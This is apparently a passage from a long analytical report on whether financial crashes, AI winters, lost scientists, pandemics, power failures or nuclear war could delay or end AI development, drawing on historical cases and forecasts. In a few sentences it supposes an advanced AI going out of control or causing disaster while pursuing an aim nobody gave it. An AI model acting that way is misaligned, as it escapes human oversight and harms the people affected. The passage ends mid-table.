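Several hyperscalers now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the same quarter, about $35 billion less than it spent. Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash left after paying for buildings and equipment) was minus $9.1 billion.

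They borrow to cover the gap. The five companies sold over $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 up to early November, roughly a fifth of all American investment-grade (safer) borrowing, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% two years earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026). The two figures may cover different periods or sets of companies, but borrowing has risen steeply by either measure.

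Bonds are only part of what the hyperscalers owe. The Bank of England puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Investors still want the bonds, and recent sales have attracted more orders than the companies could fill. But the price of insuring against a default has risen sharply. For Oracle it reached a record 325 basis points in October, which means that a lender would pay about $325,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle's debt. A rough rule converts this price into a chance of default:

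yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance / share of the loan lost in a default

If lenders expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, the price of insuring Oracle's debt implies about a 5.4% chance of default each year (0.0325 / 0.6). The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. The prices of insuring Amazon, Alphabet and Meta's debt also reached records, but were far below Oracle's.

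Developers without a large business of their own depend on a few investors, who are often also their suppliers. A hyperscaler buys shares in a developer, and the developer promises to rent the hyperscaler's data centres. The hyperscaler can then use the promised revenue to justify borrowing and building more. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to TechRadar's *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy*.

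Under these arrangements, one company's shortfall can hurt the companies tied to it. If a developer's sales fall short, its supplier loses a customer, and the shares it holds in that customer lose value. There is real demand for AI, and OpenAI expects its annual revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. Several companies may share the $1.4 trillion in commitments and have years to meet them, but the total is still twenty times that revenue.

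### If investors lose confidence

In its autumn forecasts, the IMF modelled a crash in which investors withdraw because AI falls short of expectations or earns much less than they hoped. Investment in the United States drops, Asian exports of chips and equipment suffer, and share prices plunge. World growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) instead reports that world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower.

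On either figure, the world economy would lose a fraction of the 9.6% that Bloomberg Economics expects it to lose in a war over Taiwan. A recession of that size would threaten AI mainly by cutting off funding, since it wouldn't destroy anybody's ability to do the research.

The IMF presents the crash as a scenario and doesn't say how likely it is. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, sounded more worried in November, when she described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg" (Wilkins, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (2026)). But a senior credit officer at the rating agency Moody's points out that the largest hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. Some of them would still earn money from search, advertising and online shopping if AI earned none.

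The IMF's list of possible triggers for the crash includes an advanced AI program going out of control and somebody using one for a devastating cyberattack. A worse version of the July attack on Hugging Face might therefore frighten investors before any government acted.

Data centres would survive a financial crash. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell its chips and model weights, and a competitor could buy them cheaply. Companies would keep running models that earn more than their electricity costs, but they would order fewer chips and postpone the largest training runs.

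The calculation in the previous section gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a slump cut the yearly growth of training compute from 4.1x to 1.5x for three years, and methods kept improving 3x a year. Effective compute would grow 4.5x a year instead of 12.3x, so those three years would bring as much progress as 1.8 normal years:

3 × ln(1.5 × 3) / ln(4.1 × 3) = 1.8

Development would be about 14 months behind. If methods improved by only 1.6x a year, because researchers had fewer chips for experiments, the delay would be nearly two years. These inputs are guesses, but a financial crash would have to be much deeper or longer than the IMF's scenario to do more than postpone AI by a few years.

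### The AI winters

People in the field call its long funding slumps "AI winters", and the two best known both followed promises that the technology couldn't keep.

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to the Science Research Council, a government body that funded university research. He saw value in industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he thought work on general-purpose robots had achieved little. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 options at each of 10 steps faces 30^10 possible sequences, or about 590 trillion, so a method that solves a toy problem can fail completely on a real one.

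The council then withdrew support from most British AI research, although a few universities, including Edinburgh, kept smaller groups going. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s, partly because Congress wanted defence money spent on projects with clear military uses.

Research continued with less money. Researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed the programming language Prolog, and a group at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by following several hundred rules written by hand. After a slump of about ten years, large-scale British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to a Japanese project to build a new generation of computers for AI.

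By then companies were selling programs like MYCIN as "expert systems". Many customers ran them on specialised computers called Lisp machines. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less. Expert systems were also costly to maintain, because people had to write and correct the rules, and they failed on cases the rules didn't cover. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

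The research that led to today's models survived all this. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust the numbers in a neural network. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs was using it to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, another kind of neural network. Neural networks attracted large investments only after 2012, when one trained on two graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

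The second winter almost certainly set the field back by less than 25 years. In 1990 no budget could have bought the computing power of those two graphics chips, so neural networks would have had to wait for better hardware anyway. The cuts also fell hardest on expert systems, which turned out to be the less promising approach.

Research survived the AI winters because it was cheap. A few professors and students with ordinary computers could keep working on an idea for a decade. They couldn't carry out a frontier training run, so a modern winter would stop the largest runs first and leave people working on methods at small scale. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that methods improve slowly at that scale. A new winter could therefore slow progress more than the earlier ones did, even if no ideas were lost.

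It would also need a different cause. Investors abandoned expert systems because customers stopped finding them worth the money. Today's companies have paying customers, but are vulnerable because they have promised to spend far more than those customers currently pay.

### What scientists are worth compared with buildings

The companies' other asset is their staff. German universities provide unusually good evidence of what happens when an institution loses its staff, because they lost scientists and buildings at different times and in different places.

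From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Neither event had much to do with how well a particular department was doing, so *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) treats them as natural experiments and compares the output of departments with heavy losses to that of departments with light ones.

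Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not persist. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. On a normal bell curve, a fall of 0.2 would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 to about the 48th.)

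The people left behind seem to have coped better than their departments. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran cite two earlier papers by Waldinger on the same dismissals, which found that doctoral students suffered when their supervisors left but that the remaining colleagues did not become less productive. The departments probably declined because they lost good people and failed to find equally good replacements.

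The four-to-one ratio surely doesn't carry over to AI, because a mathematician in 1935 could work almost anywhere, while an AI team can't train a frontier model without chips. Waldinger's other finding, that departments replaced buildings but never fully replaced people, is more relevant. With enough money, a company can buy new chips within a few years, provided somebody still makes them. But few people have run a training job on 100,000 chips, and some of what they know has never been written down.

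The United States gained part of what Germany lost when Jewish chemists emigrated. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared US patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists, and found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Some chemists may have emigrated because their field was already thriving in America, so the paper also used the fields of all dismissed chemists to predict which fields émigrés would work in, and again found a substantial increase. The increase came largely from American researchers who were new to these fields. In the 1950s, patenting was still above its earlier level, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

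### Soviet science after 1991

The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest scientific establishments, and in the late 1980s about 97% of its funding came from the state budget, so it had almost no other source of money when the state collapsed. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that government spending on civilian science in Russia fell about fivefold during the 1990s. By 1998, research and development employed 44% as many people as in 1990.

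Estimates imply that only 2 to 4% of the people who left Russian science in the worst years, around 1992 and 1993, continued their research in another country. This figure combines two estimates: for every scientist who emigrated, ten took jobs in other parts of the Russian economy, and only 20 to 40% of the emigrants stayed in science. Dezhina and Graham warn that nobody collected reliable data on any of this. Many of the scientists who officially kept their jobs also spent most of their time on other work.

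The few Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad included many of the best. Borjas and Doran traced 12,224 Soviet mathematicians through their publications and found that about 1,050 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Before 1992, those 336 had published on average ten more papers each than the mathematicians who stayed. Between 1992 and 2008, they published 20 more than the average American mathematician.

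Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields during decades of isolation, which let Borjas and Doran distinguish the Americans who faced new competition from those who did not. Americans in the fields where the Soviets were strong became less productive, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total output of mathematics.

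This seems to conflict with the German case, where émigrés drew more Americans into their fields. The number of jobs probably explains the difference. American universities were not hiring many more mathematicians in the early 1990s, so a newcomer often took a post that an American would have filled, while industrial chemistry had more room to grow. AI companies now have plenty of money for salaries. But researchers also need chips, and if one company failed, its staff would have to share the chips at the others.

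Keeping scientists at work can be cheap. In 1993 the financier George Soros funded one-time grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time, for former Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists just above and just below that cut-off. For those near the cut-off, the grant more than doubled their publications and made them much more likely to stay in science. Over 28,000 scientists received grants, and these individual payments totaled about $14 million.

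The money had less effect in Moscow, where, Ganguli notes, scientists had better alternatives. AI researchers have even better ones, but paying 1,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, little more than 1% of what Amazon spent on property and equipment in one quarter. A government or a rich company could afford to keep a core team together through almost any slump, though supplying it with new chips would cost far more.

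Russian science took a long time to recover. Dezhina and Graham saw the first signs of recovery between 1999 and 2001, while *The 1979 Iranian Revolution and the Lost Decade of Science* (2025) dates the start of the recovery to 2006, when the Russian government began tying funding to assessments of research.

### China's lost decade

Research in China was interrupted more completely and recovered faster. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, Mao Zedong's government closed the universities and sent scientists and engineers to farms and factories. In 1973 only one Chinese paper appeared in the 2,300 journals that the Science Citation Index listed as most central. In 1982, six years after the Cultural Revolution ended, Chinese scientists published 932.

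Some of that growth came from researchers being allowed to publish abroad again, so the figures exaggerate both the collapse and the recovery. The government also acted quickly once it changed its mind. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping proposed sending thousands of students and researchers abroad, and some later returned to rebuild Chinese research.

The missing graduates remained a problem for much longer. Jin, Li and Rousseau (2004) counted the papers that Chinese scientists of each age published between 1995 and 2000, and could still see the effects of the Cultural Revolution. In *Education and Innovation*, Huang, Phillips and colleagues studied company heads who had turned 18 while the universities were closed, and found that more than 30 years later they were less inclined to spend on research (NBER, *Disruptions in Education Stunt Innovation in the Long Term*).

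China could recover quickly because the rest of the world had kept doing research. Its students could learn from foreign professors, and its scientists could read ten years of new work. Russia in the 1990s had the same advantage but lacked the money to use it. In Iran, an intermediate case, the government closed the universities for three years from 1980, and scientific output stagnated until the late 1990s before growing rapidly.

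### Does research die, or does it move?

Research moves to another country when someone there will pay for it and the researchers are free to leave. Both conditions held for the German chemists who moved to the United States. China's scientists could not leave, so their work stopped until the government changed course. Most Soviet scientists could leave after 1991, but there were far more of them than foreign universities would hire, and most of those who gave up science found other jobs at home.

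None of these cases stopped a science worldwide. German departments never fully recovered, but chemistry kept advancing in other countries. The world's best work was delayed by much less than the six to fifteen years that national recoveries took.

If a single AI company failed, its research could easily move to competitors. Its staff and chips would mostly be in the same country as the competitors that wanted them, and engineers can change employers easily. Research would be delayed for some time while teams re-formed.

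Research couldn't move as easily if all the leading American companies cut back together. American researchers wouldn't go to China in large numbers, because both governments treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. Many would probably take ordinary software jobs, as Soviet physicists went into business. Chinese developers, who have weaker models and fewer advanced chips, would then lead. If they were a year behind, progress would be delayed by at least a year, and probably longer because they could no longer copy from a leader.

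The First World War, and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed, cut researchers off from leading work abroad. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger) compared scientists who relied on the latest foreign research with those who relied on research from home. Losing access to the foreign work reduced the output of basic science and its use in new technology.

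A war can also damage research without driving much of it abroad. After Russia's invasion, Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers, and only about 5% of the most prolific were publishing from foreign institutions, according to Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*. That is a much smaller decline than Russia's own in the 1990s, even though 22% of Ukraine's top universities had suffered physical damage. People apparently kept working as long as they had jobs. (Travel restrictions on men of military age may also have kept some of them in the country.)

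### Published methods, open weights and several developers

Many people in the field would say that worry about individual companies is misplaced. Researchers have published the basic methods of modern AI, including the transformer. Companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of their models. At least half a dozen developers could carry on if one of them disappeared.

The survival of published papers and open models is a very strong argument against a permanent end to AI research. The papers would remain if the companies that funded them went bankrupt, and thousands of people already have copies of the models. Even if every frontier company closed, an ordinary university could teach students to build a small language model, and new companies could start from open weights.

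The argument is weaker against delay, because people learn less from published methods than one might expect. American mathematicians could buy translations of Soviet journals throughout the Cold War, but the share of their citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled after the Soviet collapse brought the two groups into contact. Their citations of old Soviet papers, which had been available all along, rose by 40% relative to the earlier trend. Borjas and Doran also recount that in 1962 NASA announced the discovery of a radiation belt that Soviet rockets had found in 1959, even though two Soviet journals had already reported it in English translation.

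Frontier companies also keep many of their methods secret. The transformer is public knowledge, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it keeps a training run stable on its newest chips. The GDPx results suggest that open models lag well behind the leaders.

Having several developers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If n developers each have a chance p of failing in a given downturn, and there is also a chance c of a shock that takes all of them down together, then

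chance that all fail = c + (1 − c) × p^n

Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is 0.03%. If there is also a 5% chance of a shock that makes every developer fail, the total rises to just over 5%, and adding another five developers would barely change it.

The American developers depend on the same chip factories, the same bond market and often the same few hyperscalers. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A crash that made Anthropic's investors cut back would probably hit OpenAI's investors too.

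Chinese developers give the field more protection than another American company would, because a collapse on Wall Street would not necessarily stop them. They have their own investors and a government that could pay for their work if those investors withdrew. Alphabet and Meta, which can pay for research out of advertising revenue, are also less exposed than developers that must keep raising money. A financial crash could easily eliminate the weakest companies and delay the rest, but it would end frontier work altogether only if the richest American companies ran out of cash and the Chinese government became unwilling to fund the work.

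## How severe would a catastrophe have to be to end AI development?

A financial crash leaves factories, power grids and engineers in place, so AI development can resume when funding returns. War, disease and famine can destroy the infrastructure and kill the engineers. How far they would set AI back depends on what is lost and for how long, and only loosely on how many people die.

### What scholars mean by collapse

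The anthropologist Joseph Tainter wrote in 1988 that a society has collapsed when it shows a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", a definition that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse* reproduces. Complexity means roughly how many specialised roles and institutions a society has. In Tainter's explanation of collapse, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers or canals, all of which take labour and energy. In a chapter published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, he argues that the benefit of each further investment eventually shrinks, slowly at first and then faster. Societies are then left with little to spare when a drought or an invasion comes.

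In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) defines societal collapse more strictly, as the failure of a government, the failure of an economy and the death of a large part of the population happening together, fairly quickly and with lasting effect. He counts each of these alone as a limited kind of collapse. Societal collapse in his sense is rare, and most states that have ended did so without it.

Real collapses vary a lot. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi, lost half its people in about fifty years, and the rest had left a little over a century later. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but the eastern half of its empire lasted another thousand years.

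Many historians and archaeologists now prefer the word "transformation" to "collapse", and Kemp partly agrees. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen towns, coins and soldiers disappear within her lifetime, while an aristocrat in southern France noticed little change except a new tax collector. Peace Magazine's review of Kemp's book, *Goliath's Curse*, questions whether one theory can explain both fast and slow collapses.

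Kemp also argues that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% and infant mortality by 24%. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse, which he blames mainly on Western donors withdrawing aid. The losses in education matter more for AI than the gains in health, because a chip factory needs trained engineers, as well as suppliers on several continents.

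### Do states become more fragile as they age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, borrowed a method that medical researchers use to study death rates. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then:

h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

where n(t) is the number of states that reached age t and d(t) is the number of those that ended within the following year. If h is constant, a young state is as likely to end as an old one, and the share surviving to age t is e^(−ht). If states age, h rises with t.

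Scheffer and colleagues studied the dates of 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so almost nobody lives past 100, while a few states last for a very long time. A second database, with 291 polities, showed a similar pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

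Other studies found different patterns. Samuel Arbesman's earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires found that the risk of collapse did not change as an empire aged. *Cliophysics*, which studied African polities, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then low, then high again.

A bigger problem is that the main result counts some events as endings that need not interrupt building or farming. The dates behind it, whose compilation Kemp (2024) describes in his paper *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, include changes of dynasty and Rome's change from republic to empire. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a computer model of Old World states. Only 30% of the modelled states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. But all of the largest modelled empires collapsed from within, because no neighbour was big enough to conquer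 them.

Kemp's book gives an average lifespan of 326 years for all states and 155 for empires of more than a million square kilometres. The average for empires implies about a 0.65% chance of ending each year, or 6% over a decade. This is a very rough guide to the United States or China, and most of those empires ended in ways that would not have shut factories down. The risk rises as states age, but it takes two centuries to do so, so ageing hardly changes the figure for a single decade. The data on past states therefore give little reason to expect a collapse within the next few years in particular.

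### From a depression to a nuclear war

The table lists five catastrophes. The delays are rough estimates, and they assume that somebody tries to resume.

| Catastrophe | What fails first | Likely delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deep worldwide depression | Money for new chips | 2–3 years |
| War that closes Taiwan's fabs | Supply of new chips | 1–4 years |
| Severe pandemic | Staff at fabs, ports and power stations | 1–3 years |
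| Months without power across a continent | Data centres | 6 months to 2 years |
| Nuclear war with famine | Power, fabs and trade together | Decades or longer |

Between 1929 and 1933, American output fell by about a quarter and industrial production by about half. If a similar slump stopped all growth in training compute for four years, but methods kept improving by 3x a year, AI would progress as much as it normally would in 1¾ years. If methods improved by 1.6x a year, it would make only ¾ of a year's normal progress. The slump would therefore delay AI by between 2¼ and 3¼ years.

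Research does not always shrink with the economy. American manufacturers employed about 6,300 people in research in 1927, nearly 11,000 in 1933 and almost 28,000 in 1940. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, judging by productivity. But a depression would hurt AI more than the Great Depression hurt the laboratories of the 1930s, because a frontier training run costs far more than the salaries of a few chemists.

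A war over Taiwan could delay AI longer than a depression would, although the war would probably damage the world economy less. A regional war elsewhere would usually delay AI much less, as the helium shortage showed.

The influenza of 1918 killed about 2% of the world's people. Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimate that it cut output per person by about 6% in the typical country, so even a very deadly pandemic can reduce output less than a depression does. But people kept going to work in 1918. If a disease were lethal enough to keep people at home, data centres could run for a while with few staff, but chip factories need engineers on site, and both depend on power stations that need staff.

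If illness and fear closed every chip fab for two or three years, AI development would fall behind by roughly one to two and a half years. Most of the necessary skills would survive even if a tenth of the population died. This estimate is little better than a guess, because no pandemic with a very high death rate has ever struck an industrial economy.

Power cuts usually end quickly because the equipment is undamaged. In August 2003 a blackout hit some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had electricity again within two days. For an outage to last months, something would have to wreck many large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and often take more than a year to deliver. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a solar storm as strong as the one of 1859 could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years,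 at a cost of $0.6 to $2.6 trillion. That estimate is for a regional outage, and one across a whole continent would be much worse.

Chip fabs take longer to recover than the grid. When a winter storm in February 2021 cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, for a few days, production took more than a month to return to normal. If North America lost power for six months, its AI developers would lose those months and then have to repair cooling systems and networks, while Chinese developers could keep working. Most of the American chips would survive, but a government struggling to pump water and feed its cities probably wouldn't restore power to AI first.

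Nuclear war is the only one of the five that could plausibly stop AI development for decades. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Scientists dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to stay aloft. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found a much smaller effect on the climate.

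India and Pakistan make no frontier chips, so a nuclear war between them would affect AI through food shortages. Taiwan and South Korea, which make advanced chips, import most of their grain, and exporters facing famine at home might refuse to sell. An American–Russian war could destroy data centres, grids and fabs directly. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated in 1979 that ten missiles could destroy almost two-thirds of US oil-refining capacity, and far fewer sites make advanced chips than refine oil.

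### Would AI stop before civilization did?

Advanced chips need hundreds of inputs from many countries, and a fab can't make them if even one essential input is missing. A catastrophe that closed borders for years would cut off some of those inputs. People can farm, govern and run steel mills with much less help from abroad, which suggests that AI development would stop long before civilization collapsed.

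Suppose a fab needs 500 essential inputs, each with a 1% chance of being lost. The chance that all of them arrive is

0.99^500 = 0.7%

so production almost certainly stops. But if engineers could find a substitute for nine out of ten lost inputs, the chance that production continues would be

0.999^500 = 61%

The numbers are invented, and real losses would come in clusters, but the example shows that the argument depends on substitution. Fabs can survive a great deal of disruption if they can replace most of what they lose.

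The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's people and cut many trade routes, yet computing advanced. Colossus, an electronic machine that British engineers built to break German ciphers, was working by early 1944. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, for the US Army in late 1945. Location mattered a good deal, however. In Berlin, Allied bombs destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had completed in 1941.

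The United States also had to find a substitute for natural rubber during the war, after Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of its supply. American factories had made only 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941, and by 1945 they were making about 70,000 tons a month. However, chemists already knew how to make it, and the government paid for the plants. Replacing ASML would be harder, since the industry spent about two decades getting EUV lithography from the laboratory into mass production.

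German arms output roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, despite heavy bombing. It collapsed after bombers wrecked the railways that carried its coal and parts. This favours the argument from trade, because factories that had withstood attack could not keep producing without deliveries.

Economists disagree about whether the war sped up technology overall. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat find that American regions where the government funded wartime research produced more patents for decades afterwards. Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war because firms had to switch to unfamiliar products. For AI, which technologies governments fund probably matters more than whether technology speeds up overall. Governments paid for computers because they were useful in the war, and they would have the same reason to pay for AI.

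The pandemic of 2020–2022 is a closer match, because it disrupted the modern chip supply chain. World output fell by about 3% in 2020. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales dropped, and by the time demand returned, chipmakers had promised the capacity to other customers. As a result, carmakers built millions fewer cars in 2021.

AI developers fared much better during the pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue more than tripled between the financial years ending in January 2020 and January 2022, partly because it bought the networking company Mellanox. Worldwide chip sales grew in both pandemic years. The chip shortage arose mostly because demand grew faster than supply, and AI buyers were well placed to get the chips they wanted.

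Neither case tests the argument fully. In the Second World War, American industry was out of the bombers' reach. During the pandemic, Taiwan's chip factories never closed for long. Technology kept advancing because at least one capable producer escaped the damage, and wealthy customers or governments wanted its products. ASML and TSMC, the tightest bottlenecks in AI's supply chain, have no equal that could take over in the same way.

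The argument therefore seems right that a catastrophe could halt the growth of AI, but it overstates how easily one could stop development altogether. A world that lost its advanced fabs but kept its governments, universities and most of its power stations would build no new frontier chips for years, though its developers could still use the chips they had. To halt frontier work quickly, a catastrophe would have to cut off electricity or destroy social order in every country with a large stock of chips. A catastrophe that severe would be close to a collapse in Kemp's sense.

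### When AI causes the catastrophe

Most of these catastrophes have little to do with how capable AI is. Others become more likely as it improves, because somebody could use a model to make a disease or attack a power grid, or a model could do serious damage by accident.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for a report published in 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to about 0.4% if AI models and companies that synthesise DNA also had stronger safeguards. A pandemic that killed 100,000 people would not stop AI development, since COVID-19 killed many times more and did not stop it. But the experts thought the risk of a pandemic depended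 strongly on AI's abilities and on these safeguards.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe severe enough to interrupt development starts at 0.3% and doubles every year. After five years, the total chance is

1 − (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.988 × 0.976 × 0.952) = 9%

compared with 1.5% if it had stayed at 0.3%. More than half of the risk falls in the fifth year. If the threshold for autonomy came after four years instead of five, the chance of an interruption beforehand would drop to about 4%.

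A catastrophe of this kind would therefore tend to come late, when developers already had powerful models and knew most of what they needed to build an autonomous one. Anyone who resumed development would have less left to do than after a random disaster today. Slower progress would give people more time to build defences, but it would also lengthen the period in which dangerous models existed, so it wouldn't necessarily lower the risk.

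Who or what was responsible also matters. A terrorist can misuse a model that only follows instructions, so misuse can happen before AI has any aims of its own. If a model caused a disaster while pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, AI would already be autonomous in that sense, and the disaster would have come too late to prevent that. An accident can halt work without destroying anything, as the pauses after this summer's security breaches showed.

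### How likely do forecasters think a global catastrophe is?

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages, and the rules rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Some participants were experts on particular risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

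*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports forecasts of two outcomes by 2100: human extinction, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now be over 800 million people. The median expert gave the catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction a 6% chance. The median superforecaster gave the catastrophe 9% and extinction 1%.

If the risk were the same every year, a chance P over N years would imply a hazard of

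h = −ln(1 − P) / N

If the risk were constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 9% would come to 0.12% a year, or about 0.6% over any five years. The experts' 20% would come to 0.29% a year, or about 1.4% over any five years. The risk may well not be constant, particularly if much of it comes from AI.

The two groups disagreed mostly about AI. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2%. The figures for nuclear weapons were 8% and 4%. Much of the experts' total therefore comes from disasters that AI itself would cause, and these might happen after AI had become autonomous, too late to prevent it.

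The tournament's definition is also a poor fit for the question of what would halt AI. A blockade of Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips while killing relatively few people. A famine could kill 800 million people, mainly in poor countries, without closing any data centres. The forecasts cover the worst catastrophes in the table but leave out most of those that would only delay AI.

Such forecasts are hard to check. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of extinction caused by AI, which experts put at 3% and superforecasters at 0.4%. If people are still alive in 2100, both groups will have given that outcome nearly the same probability (97% and 99.6%), so it will do little to show whose forecast was better. Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since resolved, and on AI the superforecasters were too cautious. Their median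 forecast gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and models from two companies did so that July. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was also too low.

In the spring of 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%.

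## Would AI be developed again after a collapse?

A collapse would end AI permanently only if nobody ever rebuilt the industries that make advanced chips. To rebuild them, survivors would need food, energy, a reason to make the effort, and skills that few people have today.

### How many people would have to survive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's people. She thinks extinction within a generation is exceedingly unlikely in the mildest case and "fairly unlikely" in the worst, which would leave about 800,000 people. Survivors could live on supplies left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm or fish. One to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already.

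Her calculation is simple. If survivors live in n separate groups, and each group has a chance w of dying out, then

chance that every group dies out = w^n

Eight million survivors in groups of 10,000 would make 800 groups. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is only 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a long nuclear winter would hit many of them at once. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

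### Farming began many times, industry once

People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Cities also arose independently in Mesopotamia and Mexico. Inventions that unconnected people keep making probably don't depend much on luck. Survivors of a collapse would also have crops that farmers had spent thousands of years improving.

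Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. The philosopher William MacAskill concedes in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* (2022) that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and weren't close to industrialising. But the lack of a second industrial revolution proves little, because other countries could copy Britain's.

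### How long would rebuilding take?

Rodriguez also tried to estimate this, in a draft from 2019 and 2020 that she later published with a warning that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She assumed that survivors fall all the way back to hunting and gathering, but start farming again within years. The conditions for industry then arise at random, after m years on average:

chance of industry within t years = 1 − e^(−t/m)

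Her best guess for m is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic estimate is 90,000 years, which would mean that only about one history in ten industrialises as early as ours did. She then estimated how much faster survivors would industrialise than the first farmers did.

| What would change the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer easy resources | 0.5–1.5x |
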